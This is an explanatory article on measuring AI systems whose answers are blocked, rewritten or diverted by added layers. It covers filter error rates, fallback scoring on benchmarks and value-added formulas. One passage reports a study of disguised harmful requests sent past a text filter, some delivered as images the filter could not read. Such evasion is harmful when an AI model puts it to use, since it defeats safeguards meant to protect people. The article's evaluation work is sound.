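# Evaluating AI systems whose outputs are blocked, rewritten or replaced by added layers

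## What does it mean to override an AI system's output?

In many AI products, developers surround the trained model with other software that can withhold its answer, edit it or pass the question to a different model. Lenders do something similar with credit scores. A model estimates the chance that an applicant will default, but the lender may refuse the loan under a company rule regardless of the estimate. Anyone evaluating such a system has to distinguish the model's output from the output that somebody received.

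The *base model* is the trained model with nothing added around it. A *layer* is any component outside the base model that can block, rewrite, replace or redirect the model's input or output. A *guardrail* is a layer meant to prevent harmful or forbidden outputs. The *deployed system* is the base model together with all its layers. The *base output* is what the base model produced, or would have produced without the layers, and the *final output* is what the user or decision-maker receives. An *override* occurs when a layer or a person makes the final output differ from the base output. The *override rate* is the share of all cases in which this happens.

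*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) describes a model M that receives a prompt x and generates an output y. A guardrail then determines y′, the text that reaches the user. An override is any case where y′ differs from y. This notation leaves out layers that act before the model answers. Many products have those too, so it helps to follow one request from start to finish.

### The path of a request

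Suppose a customer asks a ride-booking assistant why a trip cost $30. The message goes first to an input filter, usually a *classifier*, a model trained to sort texts into categories such as "allowed" and "forbidden". In Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for building on AI models, the filter checks the message against each policy the developer has configured. If the filter intervenes, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the customer gets a preset message and Bedrock discards the model's work, so the developer has no base output to compare with the refusal.

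Input filters may examine more than the typed message. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the company, which makes the Claude models, also checks files, web search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

If the message passes, the system adds it to a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions from the developer that users do not normally see. Changing these instructions changes the answers without changing the model. Anthropic used this method in June 2026, when it released one new model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Tests had shown that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a new system prompt on the claude.ai website largely fixed the problem, and Anthropic planned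 to address it through training in later models. A company that built its own application on the same model, with its own system prompt, would not have had the fix made on claude.ai.

A layer can also act while the base model generates its answer. Anthropic attaches a *probe* to Fable 5 to guard against misuse for cyberattacks. This is a classifier that works on the model's activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes text. The probe screens all traffic and sends whatever looks suspicious to a separate language model, and the decision to block depends on both verdicts. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) points out that filters outside the model have no access to its activations. Each of these filters also needs its own run of a guard model.

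An output filter then checks the finished answer. Filtering adds a delay, because the question and the answer are each held until a filter has checked them. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) designed the input and output filters they built for Uber, described in *Persona Guardrail*, with this delay in mind.

Some products show an answer piece by piece while the model is still generating it. In Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, the filter can cut off such an answer after the user has read the first part. If the filter is down or too slow, the answer goes out unfiltered, and the only notice the application receives is an error entry attached to the response, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. Two customers who send the same question an hour apart may therefore be using different deployed systems.

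Developers deliberately layer safeguards, a strategy the International AI Safety Report (2025) describes as defence-in-depth. They combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one does less damage.

### Five kinds of override

Blocking is the simplest kind of override. A user who asks the ride-booking assistant for a medical diagnosis gets a fixed refusal or no reply. In Microsoft's service, the application receives an error if the question is blocked. If the answer is blocked, the application usually receives an empty answer, marked as removed by a content filter.

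A layer can also rewrite part of an answer and keep the rest. According to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, Bedrock's filters for personal information replace a name with the tag {NAME} and an email address with {EMAIL}. For example, "Maria Lopez will call you" becomes "{NAME} will call you".

Other layers act earlier, changing the prompt or the model's internal activity so that the model never produces an unaltered answer. The original system card for Fable 5, quoted in Willison (2026), announced such a layer for requests about building advanced language models. Anthropic planned to limit the model's effectiveness by modifying the prompt, adding *steering vectors* (sets of numbers that push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction) or using *parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, which trains a small number of weights instead of the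 whole model. These measures count as layers because a component outside the base model switches them on for particular requests. Users would have received weaker answers without being told. Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and it made the safeguard visible after heavy criticism, as Fortune (2026) reported. Changes to the prompt need not be secret or hostile. Microsoft openly lists prompt transformation among its default safety features.

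A *fallback* sends the flagged request to a different, usually weaker, model. Fable 5, for example, sends most flagged questions to one of Anthropic's less capable Opus models. By Anthropic's count, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. The user still gets an answer, and it may be a good one.

The last kind occurs mainly with models that produce scores. Suppose a lender approves every applicant whose estimated chance of default is below 5%, but refuses anyone who has had a bankruptcy in the past year. The lender would refuse an applicant with an estimate of 2% and a recent bankruptcy. The bankruptcy rule has replaced the score, and the applicant would have been refused even with an estimate of 0.1%. A loan officer who refuses the applicant by hand makes the same kind of override without a written rule.

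### Refusals that come from training

Many refusals are not overrides. Developers also train their models to decline certain requests, and such a refusal is the base output. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) treats safety training and external guardrails as separate strategies. Safety training changes the base model, whereas a developer can attach, update or remove an external guardrail without retraining the model. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues from the Fable 5 episode that a developer's stated aims for training cannot guarantee how a model will behave for users, because an added layer can alter the behaviour when the model runs.

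A trained model may write that it cannot help with a request, and a filter may return a preset sentence to the same effect, so the two kinds of refusal look much the same to a user. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated them in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. In their test, a blocked request got a fixed refusal text and never reached the model. They counted exact copies of that text as the guardrail's refusals and used a second model to identify refusals among the remaining answers. Telling them apart is easy for whoever runs the test, but an outsider does not know the fixed text and has to guess where a refusal came from.

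Their counts show how misleading a combined total of refusals can be. They sent 100 disguised harmful requests at a time to two small models behind one text filter. When the filter received the requests as an attacker would send them, it produced 41 to 45% of the refusals, and the models produced the rest. The filter's share was 0% when the harmful text arrived as an image, which it could not process. Its share rose to 99% when they gave it the plain request behind the disguise, which no filter in real use would have. These shares do not measure how much harm the filter prevented, but a developer who credits every refusal to the filter could be wrong about almost all of them.

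The two kinds of refusal also tend to occur on the same requests. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that external monitors flag requests the model would decline anyway more often than requests it would answer. When both would refuse a request, removing the monitor would change little except the wording of the reply.

Fallbacks can cause similar confusion. The Claude apps label each answer with the model that wrote it, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that even professional testers could not easily tell whether Fable 5 or a lesser model had answered under the same name.

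### The older parallel: adjusted forecasts

Businesses were overriding software outputs long before chatbots. For example, a supermarket's software might forecast that a shop will sell 400 crates of lemonade next week. A planner who knows that a street festival is coming raises the figure to 500, and the shop sells 480. The software's forecast is the base output, the planner's adjustment is the override, and 500 is the final output. The software's forecast was off by 80 crates and the planner's by 20, so the adjustment helped. *Value added* is the quality of the final output minus the quality of the base output on the same cases.

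The parallel holds wherever the original output and its replacement are both recorded and a later outcome can show which was closer. Credit scoring nearly meets these conditions, since a borrower who gets a loan either repays it or does not. The parallel is weaker for chatbot filters.

A filter is automatic, whereas the planner chose which forecast to change and acted on information missing from the software's data. A filter applies one procedure to every request, mostly to the same text that the model receives. This makes filters easier to study than planners in one respect. A planner who has seen the sales figures cannot make the forecast afresh, but a developer can run a filter on real cases in a *shadow test*, where the system records the filter's verdicts without acting on them. AWS offers this as "detect mode", and Pal and colleagues used a shadow phase at Uber to find legitimate requests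 that their first list of permitted topics had missed.

However, a filter does not always give the same text the same verdict. AWS automatically updates the models behind its filters, so a verdict may change from one month to the next. Filters also reversed about 11% of their verdicts on questions and about 8% on answers when She et al. added harmless reference documents to the text under review.

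The other, more fundamental weakness is that deciding whether text is "harmful" takes judgement, unlike counting crates of lemonade. Microsoft uses written scales to grade text as safe, low, medium or high. Its violence scale places a sentence defending the physical punishment of children at "low", and its hate scale places a sentence against hiring old people at "medium". Reasonable people could grade both differently. The default threshold for these categories is medium, and customers can change it. At Uber, Pal and colleagues let the owner of each assistant decide whether it should reject harmless but off-topic questions, so blocking a request for a poem can be correct in one product and a mistake in another. OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* requires a label on every test case stating which guardrails should react, so an error rate from such a test measures agreement with whoever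 wrote the labels.

### False positives and false negatives

Once someone has decided which requests count as harmful, a filter can err by flagging a harmless request (a *false positive*) or by letting a harmful one through (a *false negative*). The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful.

| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 16 | 4 (false negatives) | 20 |
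| Harmless request | 49 (false positives) | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The filter flags 80% of the harmful requests and only 5% of the harmless ones. But 49 of its 65 flags, about three in four, are on harmless requests, because those are much more common. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because the filter is right in 947 cases out of 1,000, while a filter that never flagged anything would be right in 980.

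Real tests show the same gap between accuracy and safety. On Pal and colleagues' own benchmark, a generic guardrail gave the right verdict 85.7% of the time but approved a quarter of what it should have stopped. Their own design was right 95.9% of the time and approved 4.7% of what it should have stopped.

A developer can usually trade false negatives for false positives, or the reverse, by making the filter stricter or looser. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it feared the model could help with weapons. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally reacts to dangerous material, but the 85% drop includes both correct and mistaken overrides, so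 it alone cannot show how many false positives disappeared or whether false negatives rose.

For some policies, no computable guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a language model that can produce any finite text, such a guard exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the policy. One direction of the proof is short, because a guard that made no errors would itself be such an algorithm. Where no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The theorem doesn't give an error rate for any filter in use, and a simple policy, such as a list of banned words, can have a perfect guard.

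## Should developers test the model, the layers or the whole system?

What developers should test depends on the decision the results will inform. To find out what a thief could do with a stolen copy of a model, they have to test the model without its added layers. To find out whether a filter works, they have to test it on requests that the model would otherwise answer. A customer choosing between two products needs results for the deployed systems. A product can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so a score means little unless the reader knows what was tested.

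Anthropic's June 2026 releases show how large the differences can be. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same *weights* (the numbers a model learns in training) and differ only in the layers around them.

### One model, two products

Anthropic offers Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. Fable 5 has classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier language model development, and *distillation* (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Partners using Mythos 5 may still encounter some layers, because Anthropic lifts different safeguards for different groups. According to its launch announcement, it lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for partners who defend important software and planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for selected researchers.

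What happens to a flagged request depends on how the customer reaches the model. In the Claude apps, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time. Software that calls Fable 5 through the API gets only a refusal and a reason for it by default. Its developer can ask Anthropic's servers to retry flagged requests on Opus 4.8, or write code that does so. The same chemistry question can therefore get a good answer in the app and a refusal through the API.

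Anthropic says Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback. The launch figure of fewer than 5% of sessions with a fallback counts sessions rather than requests. If a user sends 50 requests in one session and the classifier flags one, the whole session counts as having a fallback, but only 2% of the requests do. The figure is also an average over all users. Most biology and chemistry questions were diverted at launch, so a biologist might meet a fallback every day and a lawyer might never meet one.

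The share varied widely between tests. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, recorded fallbacks on 2% of the tasks in GDPval-AA, its test of office work. Anthropic recorded them in 20.9% of trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks. On ExploitBench, where a model has to build attacks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts.

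### Which configuration Anthropic tested

For cybersecurity, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with all safeguards off to find out what the underlying model could do. In one test, which involved turning known Firefox crashes into working attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Anthropic published no comparable scores for Fable 5, reasoning that the classifiers fire so consistently on such tasks that Fable 5 performs like Opus 4.8. The gap between the two published scores is the capability that the layers have to hold back on this test.

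Anthropic went further in much of its testing for biological and chemical weapons, using an earlier version of the model from which it had also removed the training to refuse harmful requests. Trained refusals can make a model look less capable than it is, so a tester who wants to know the worst case has to get past them as well as the filters.

To test the layers, Anthropic gave its red-teamers (people and programs that attack a system to find its weaknesses) tasks that its older models Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. If an attacker failed, the likely reason was a refusal or a block rather than a lack of skill in the model. For the cyber results in the launch announcement, Anthropic also ran Fable 5 in a mode that blocked flagged requests without falling back to Opus 4.8, because any progress Opus 4.8 made would have counted as Fable 5's.

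A layer with a high flag rate can still act late. On ExploitBench, the flags came after 27 turns on average, and the base model had been working on the attack until then.

In Anthropic's tests on ordinary harmful requests, Mythos 5 responded harmlessly to 97.09% and Fable 5, with its classifiers on, to 96.94%, a difference within the margin of error. Adding the claude.ai system prompt raised Fable 5's figure to 98.51%. The system prompt therefore made a measurable difference on these requests, while the classifiers did not. This is plausible because the requests cover 16 policy areas and the new classifiers cover only a few subjects. Anthropic described the Fable 5 results as a snapshot of early June 2026, since it updates prompts and classifiers on a different schedule from models.

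The published results on general ability are harder to use. In the summary table of Anthropic's system card, only four benchmarks have scores for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and on three of them the scores differ by no more than half a point. Most of the science benchmarks, where the classifiers fire often, have a score for Mythos 5 alone. Mythos 5 scored 46.1% on the hard part of BioMysteryBench, a set of life-science problems. But most biologists cannot use Mythos 5, and in the app most of their questions would be answered by Opus 4.8, which scored 40%. Anthropic gave no Fable 5 score for ProgramBench, in which a model must rebuild a program from its compiled form, because the cyber classifiers block that kind of work.

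Terminal-Bench is the fourth benchmark with both scores, and the only one with a clear gap. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. It is tempting to predict the deployed system's score from its parts. If the classifiers had diverted a random 20.9% of trials, and Opus 4.8 had done as well on those as it does in general, the result would have been

0.791 × 88.0% + 0.209 × 82.7% ≈ 86.9%.

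Fable 5 scored 2.6 points less than that. The test had 89 tasks, so the shortfall may be due to chance. But the fallbacks may also have lowered the score more than the formula predicts. After a refusal, Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the trial and had to finish work that another model had begun. The flagged tasks may also be ones on which Opus 4.8 is weaker than usual. Separate tests of the two models can't establish the cause, so a developer who wants to know what users get has to test the whole system.

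### How outside testers scored diverted answers

Mythos 5 was not on general release, so most outside testers had access only to Fable 5. They had to decide how to treat questions that Opus 4.8 had answered and questions that had received no answer.

Artificial Analysis (2026) turned fallback on and counted whatever answer came back. Fable 5 took first place on its Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, with 64.9 points, but Opus 4.8 had handled part or all of about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions. This blended score is a fair estimate for a customer who also uses fallback, but it cannot show how much of the lead belongs to Fable 5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the blended score was 53%, compared with just under 46% for Opus 4.8 alone. Fallbacks occurred on 9% of the questions. If the tester had counted those as failures, the score would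 have been between 44% and 53%, a range that includes Opus 4.8's score.

Another testing firm, Vals AI, published results under both rules. According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the API refused so many questions about biology and cybersecurity that the firm used Opus 4.8 as a fallback. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* set these scores beside a second set in which every refusal counted as a failure:

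| | With fallback answers | Refusals counted as failures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% | 0.22 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% | 37.62 points |

GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The two scores differ only on questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then got right. Those make up 37.6% of the test, so Fable 5 must have refused at least that share. It can't have refused more than 44.4%, because it answered 55.56% correctly. It was therefore right on at least 89% of the questions it answered. Its fall from second place to 94th is almost entirely due to how often the classifiers fired rather than what the model knows.

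Both GPQA scores are correct, but they apply to different customers. Someone who asks such questions in the Claude app gets about 93% right, only slightly below the 94.1% Anthropic measured for Mythos 5, because Opus 4.8 is also good at them. A developer who uses the API with its default settings gets about 56% right, and most of the remaining questions go unanswered.

The Vals Index barely reflects this. If GPQA Diamond had made up even 1% of the Index, its fall would have lowered the total by 0.38 points, which is more than the total fell. The Index must consist almost entirely of tasks that the classifiers don't affect. A company's own average can mislead in the same way. Suppose 98% of its questions concern contracts and 2% concern laboratory work. A new filter leaves accuracy on contracts at 80% but cuts accuracy on laboratory questions from 90% to 10%. Overall accuracy drops only from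 80.2% to 78.6%. A manager might attribute that to chance, even though the system has become nearly useless to the laboratory. Reporting accuracy by domain would reveal the problem.

ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days and the foundation did not want to hand over its secret questions.

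When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, again alongside a Mythos version Anthropic described as the same model with different safeguards, Vals AI went a step further and published counts. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives them for a benchmark called SRE Bench, where a fallback model helped on 195 of 262 tasks. The score was 22.90% with those tasks included and 10.69% with all of them counted as failures. These figures work out at 60 and 28 solved tasks, which makes it possible to calculate a further score that leaves the diverted tasks out:

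| Scoring rule | Tasks solved | Score | Whom or what the score describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep fallback answers | 60 of 262 | 22.9% | Customers who have fallback turned on |
| Count diverted tasks as failures | 28 of 262 | 10.7% | Customers for whom a flag ends the task |
| Leave diverted tasks out | 28 of 67 | 41.8% | The model on tasks that the layers never touch |

One run of one system thus supports three scores, the highest almost four times the lowest. None of them is the base model's score, because only a run without the layers could show how many of the 195 diverted tasks the base model would have solved. The 41.8% is the easiest to misuse, because it covers only the 67 tasks that the classifiers did not divert. Comparing it with another model's result on all 262 would be unfair, since those 67 may be easier than the rest.

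### Why diverted and untouched tasks are not comparable

Agents' Last Exam is a benchmark of long professional tasks, such as setting up an engineering simulation or parsing a company's accounts. Its evaluators split Fable 5's results by whether the safeguards had brought in Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those on which Opus 4.8 was brought in. The combined pass rate was 22.0%, and the safeguards affected about 35% of tasks.

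These numbers are inconsistent. If 35% of tasks were diverted, the combined pass rate would be 0.65 × 22.8% + 0.35 × 17.6%, or about 21.0%. A combined rate of 22.0% would mean that only about 15% of tasks were diverted.

The results table in *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives only the combined 22.0% for the 152 public tasks, but whole numbers of tasks probably explain how it divides. Fable 5's pass rate of 22.8% on untouched tasks fits 23 of 101, and its 17.6% on diverted tasks fits 9 of 51. These groups add up to 152, and 51 diverted tasks are 34% of the total, close to the reported 35%. GPT-5.5's score of 23.8% on the untouched tasks fits 24 of the same 101. On these counts, Fable 5 passed 32 of 152 tasks, or 21.1%. No whole number of passes out of 152 gives 22.0%, so that figure is probably an average of repeated runs, which Sun and colleagues did for some configurations.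 If so, the diverted share of about a third is right, and the combined score comes from a slightly different set of runs.

The gap of about 5 points between 22.8% and 17.6% doesn't measure the fallback's effect, because the classifiers sorted the tasks by subject. Diverted tasks were more often about science, and science tasks may be harder or easier than the rest for any model. If Fable 5 without its layers would have passed 15% of the diverted tasks, the fallback helped, even though the diverted group has the lower pass rate. If it would have passed 30%, the fallback lowered the pass rate by about 12 points. The groups are also small. One more success among the 51 diverted tasks would have raised their pass rate by 2 points, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of 5.

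The 17.6% is not a score for Opus 4.8 either, because the switch could come in the middle of a task, and both models then contributed to the result. A sound comparison keeps the tasks the same and changes the system. In one such comparison, GPT-5.5 passed 24 tasks and Fable 5 passed 23, which shows that the two systems are about level on work that doesn't trigger Anthropic's classifiers. To measure how much the fallback lowers performance, someone would have to run Mythos 5 on the diverted tasks.

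Later results suggest that diverting tasks to the fallback model lowers scores less than it first appeared to. In the June table, Fable 5 was well ahead of Opus 4.8, by 22.0% to 15.8%. On the archived leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, which covers 147 tasks, Opus 4.8 is slightly ahead, by 27.0% to 25.7%. If the fallback model is as good as the main one on these tasks, a diversion has little effect on the score. But the estimated cost of the Opus 4.8 run had roughly doubled, so its settings had probably changed too. According to a note under the leaderboard, the version of Fable 5 that Anthropic served during testing may have differed from the model's full capability, and a new run might not reproduce the result.

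### What happened when Anthropic added a classifier

Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 for a time after the launch and brought it back in July 2026 with an additional cybersecurity classifier. Mercor, a company that publishes benchmarks of professional work, had tested the model in June and tested it again. APEX-SWE is its software benchmark, half of which consists of integration tasks and half of observability tasks, meaning the diagnosis of faults from the logs and measurements of a running service. APEX-Agents covers law, banking and consulting. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives these results:

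| | June | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE: integration | 61.33% | 59.33% | −2.0 points |
| APEX-SWE: observability | 69.67% | 50.33% | −19.3 points |
| APEX-SWE: average of both | 65.5% | 54.8% | −10.7 points |
| APEX-Agents | 43.6% | 43.3% | −0.3 points |

Mercor attributed the drop to the new classifier, which flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests and passed them to Opus 4.8. The pattern of results supports this, since scores on the office and integration tasks would probably have fallen too if Anthropic had put a weaker model behind the same name. Fault diagnosis also resembles security work, because both involve searching a system for weak points. The explanation would be much less convincing without the flat result on APEX-Agents, which serves as a control.

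The size of the drop, from 65.5% to 54.8%, is harder to explain. Opus 4.8 alone scored 45.3% on APEX-SWE. If every diverted task had received Opus 4.8's average score, the classifier would have had to divert about half of all tasks to cause that drop. This is possible, and switching models in the middle of a diagnosis may lower the score further, but Mercor's post doesn't include the number of diverted tasks.

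Other things may have changed between the two runs. Anthropic could have altered the model or its settings, and Mercor could have altered its *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and steers it through a task. Mercor's figures suggest some change on its side. Its *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reported in June that Fable 5 used 924,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 22.6 steps on an average APEX-Agents task. The July post gives 1.37 million tokens and 14.3 steps for the same original model. Both posts report that it solved 246 of 480 tasks, so Mercor may only have changed how it counts tokens and steps. A cleaner test, which only Anthropic could do, would run the system with and without the new classifier in the same week, on the same harness.

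### Why a score needs a date and a layer version

The name "Claude Fable 5" covered at least four deployed systems within three months. Anthropic launched it on June 9, changed the safeguard for AI development within two days, added the cyber classifier in July and retrained the biology classifier in August. The fallback model can also change. The Claude apps send flagged requests to the most recent Opus model, so the answers to those requests may improve when Anthropic releases a new Opus, even if Fable 5 and its classifiers stay the same. By September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5.1, flagged requests went to either Opus 4.8 or its successor, Opus 5.

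Benchmarks change too, which makes old and new scores harder to compare. Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the Intelligence Index in June, when the Index averaged ten tests. In July, when it averaged nine, the score was 60, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Fable 5.1 scored 66 in September, but Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* lists it at 53. Opus 5's score in that comparison is also lower than before, by 12 points, so the Index must have changed, not the models. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 public tasks, and its scores aren't comparable with those from the earlier sets of 152 or 147 tasks.

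The harness can change how often a layer acts. LatchBio, a bioinformatics company, ran Fable 5.1 on one of its biology benchmarks and reported that the system refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. With Opus 5, refusals were more frequent in Claude Code than in Pi on most of LatchBio's benchmarks. A refusal rate therefore describes a model, its layers, a harness and a set of tasks together.

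Testers reported different experiences with Fable 5. Vals AI found that it refused nearly all questions about cybersecurity, while the security company Endor Labs gave it 200 security-related coding tasks and saw no refusals. The tasks were different, but a count of refusals can also miss fallbacks to another model, which may help explain the results. Claude Code switches to Opus 4.8 automatically and records the switch in a separate log entry, so a tester who looks only for refusals would miss it.

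Leaderboards have begun to state some of these conditions. Artificial Analysis now puts "Default Fallback" in the name of each Fable 5.1 entry, next to the effort setting. It also reported that fallback models produced about 4% of Fable 5.1's output tokens. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 8% it reported for Fable 5, which was a share of tasks. If the diverted answers were short, 4% of the tokens could come from far more than 4% of the tasks. Vals AI's counts of diverted tasks for SRE Bench and Terminal-Bench 2.1 are more useful, because readers can recalculate those two scores under whichever rule they prefer.

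Customers usually can't see which version of a classifier is running, so the test record usually has to give the date of the test instead. A usable record would also include the fallback setting, the fallback model, the harness, the rule for scoring diverted tasks and the number of tasks diverted.

### What to retest after a change

When one component changes, some earlier test results remain valid. The table shows which tests a developer would need to repeat.

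| What changed | Base model alone | Layer alone | Deployed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Repeat | Repeat if the layer reads the model's activations | Repeat |
| A classifier or its threshold | Earlier result stands | Repeat | Repeat, including subjects the classifier should ignore |
| The fallback model | Earlier result stands | Earlier result stands | Repeat the diverted cases |
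| The system prompt | Earlier result without a prompt stands | Repeat if the layer also checks the prompt | Repeat |

Changing a model's weights can affect any layer that depends on that particular model. Anthropic ran a public competition in which people attacked Opus 4.8, which was protected by safeguards similar to Fable 5's. It cautioned that the two sets of safeguards were not identical, because each uses a probe fitted to its own model. A filter that reads only text is not fitted to a particular model, but a new model may write kinds of answers that the filter has not processed before.

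Changing only a classifier does not alter the base model's dangerous capabilities. After narrowing a biology filter, Anthropic did not need to measure again how well Mythos 5 attacks Firefox. It did need to check whether the new filter still caught dangerous requests, which tests the layer, and whether harmless work had become easier, which tests the deployed system. The system test should include subjects far from the filter's target, because Mercor's results showed a loss in ordinary debugging from the July classifier, which was meant for cyberattacks.

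Before releasing a new version of a layer, a developer can run it and the old version on the same recorded requests and look only at the cases where their verdicts differ. Customers can't do this with someone else's product, but they can keep a fixed set of their own tasks, with enough from each domain to reveal a drop in performance there, and rerun it whenever the provider announces a change. Running it at regular intervals is also useful because providers may retune their filters without an announcement.

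## How is a layer's effect on accuracy calculated?

A developer can measure a layer's effect on accuracy by scoring the base output and the final output on the same cases. Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions and gets 9,000 right, and a layer then changes 500 of the answers. Every question falls into one of four cells:

| | Final output right | Final output wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base output right | 8,860 (stayed right) | 140 (broken) | 9,000 |
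| Base output wrong | 110 (fixed) | 890 (stayed wrong) | 1,000 |
| Total | 8,970 | 1,030 | 10,000 |

The layer fixed 110 answers and broke 140, so the system gets 30 fewer questions right than the model alone, and accuracy falls from 90.0% to 89.7%. Answers that stay right or stay wrong don't affect accuracy, even if the layer rewords or replaces them.

A count of fixes alone can lead a developer to choose the wrong layer. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of correcting language models' translations of word problems into a formal language that a solver program can process. In one, the model reviewed and rewrote its own translation. The other, DRAGO, looks for faults with fixed checks and keeps a rewrite only if the checks then find fewer faults. On 2,400 translations of planning problems, the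 model's review fixed 159 and broke 254 that had been correct, while DRAGO fixed 104 and broke 12. The model's review therefore lowered accuracy by 4.0 percentage points, while DRAGO raised it by 3.8 despite fixing fewer translations.

Correction layers can also produce large gains in accuracy. *BiVerify* (2026), a method for checking and correcting a model's answers to mathematics problems, changed 261 of 1,190 answers from wrong to right and 22 from right to wrong, raising accuracy by 20 percentage points.

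### The value-added formula

Value added can also be calculated from the override rate:

value added = override rate × (accuracy after override − base accuracy on the overridden cases)

The formula works because the cases the layer doesn't change contribute the same number of right answers before and after. In the example, the layer changed 500 of 10,000 answers, an override rate of 5%. Before the change, 320 of those 500 were right (64%). The layer made 140 of the right answers wrong and corrected 110 of the 180 wrong ones, leaving 290 right (58%). Value added is therefore 5% × (58% − 64%) = −0.3 points, which matches the net loss of 30 right answers in 10,000.

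This saves work, because the developer has to score only the 500 overridden cases, before and after the override. Each case needs a base output, which doesn't exist if an input filter stopped the request before the model answered. If several layers acted on the same case, the formula gives their combined effect.

A layer's accuracy should be compared with the model's accuracy on the cases the layer changed, but a common mistake is to use the model's overall accuracy. Here, comparing 58% with 90% would suggest that the layer is 32 points worse than the model. The true gap is 6 points, because the model was right on only 64% of those cases. The same mistake can make a good layer look bad. If a layer changes 5% of cases and is right on 75% of them, where the model was right on only 40%, it adds 5% × 35 = 1.75 points to overall accuracy, even though 75% looks poor beside the model's overall 90%.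 And a layer that is right 95% of the time lowers accuracy if it acts only on easy questions that the model gets right 99% of the time.

The layer in the example was fairly good at finding errors. Of the answers it changed, 36% were wrong, compared with 10% of all answers. It lowered accuracy because it also changed many right answers and broke nearly half of them. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, give a formula that separates these effects. They built a layer that checks a model's claims about chemistry against databases and sends failed claims back to the model with the correct value. In words, their formula is:

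fall in error rate = (share wrong × share of those flagged × share of flagged ones repaired) − (share right × share of those flagged × share of flagged ones broken)

In the example, the gain is 10% × 18% × 61% = 1.1 points and the loss is 90% × 3.6% × 44% = 1.4 points. The developer can use these rates to see what to improve. If the layer flagged half as many right answers and broke the same proportion of those it flagged, it would break 70 instead of 140, and the system would gain a net 40 right answers instead of losing 30.

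The formula also implies that a layer's value depends on the model underneath. If the model makes almost no errors, the layer has almost nothing to fix, and it risks breaking a correct answer each time it wrongly flags one. For molecular formulas, Polat and colleagues' layer fixed 58 more answers than it broke on Qwen3-235B, which had an error rate of 46% without the layer. On GPT-5.5, which had an error rate of 1%, the layer broke as many answers as it fixed.

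A layer with high value added may still be the wrong choice, because an alternative, such as using the layer's model alone, may do just as well. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, had one model draft answers to GPQA Diamond, the science test on which Fable 5 refused so many questions, and a second model revise them. GPT-4o-mini's drafts were 33.3% correct, and Gemini Flash's revisions of them were 87.4% correct. Gemini Flash scored 89.9% when it answered without a draft. The 2.5-point difference amounts to five questions and may be due to chance, but the developer could have dropped the first model without measurably reducing accuracy.

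### Could the difference be due to chance?

The layer broke 140 answers and fixed 110, but another 10,000 questions might have given a different balance. *McNemar's test* estimates how easily chance could produce such a gap. If the layer were equally likely to fix an answer as to break one, the 250 answers that changed between right and wrong would split into roughly 125 and 125. The test statistic measures the distance from an even split:

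χ² = (broken − fixed)² / (broken + fixed) = 30² / 250 = 3.6

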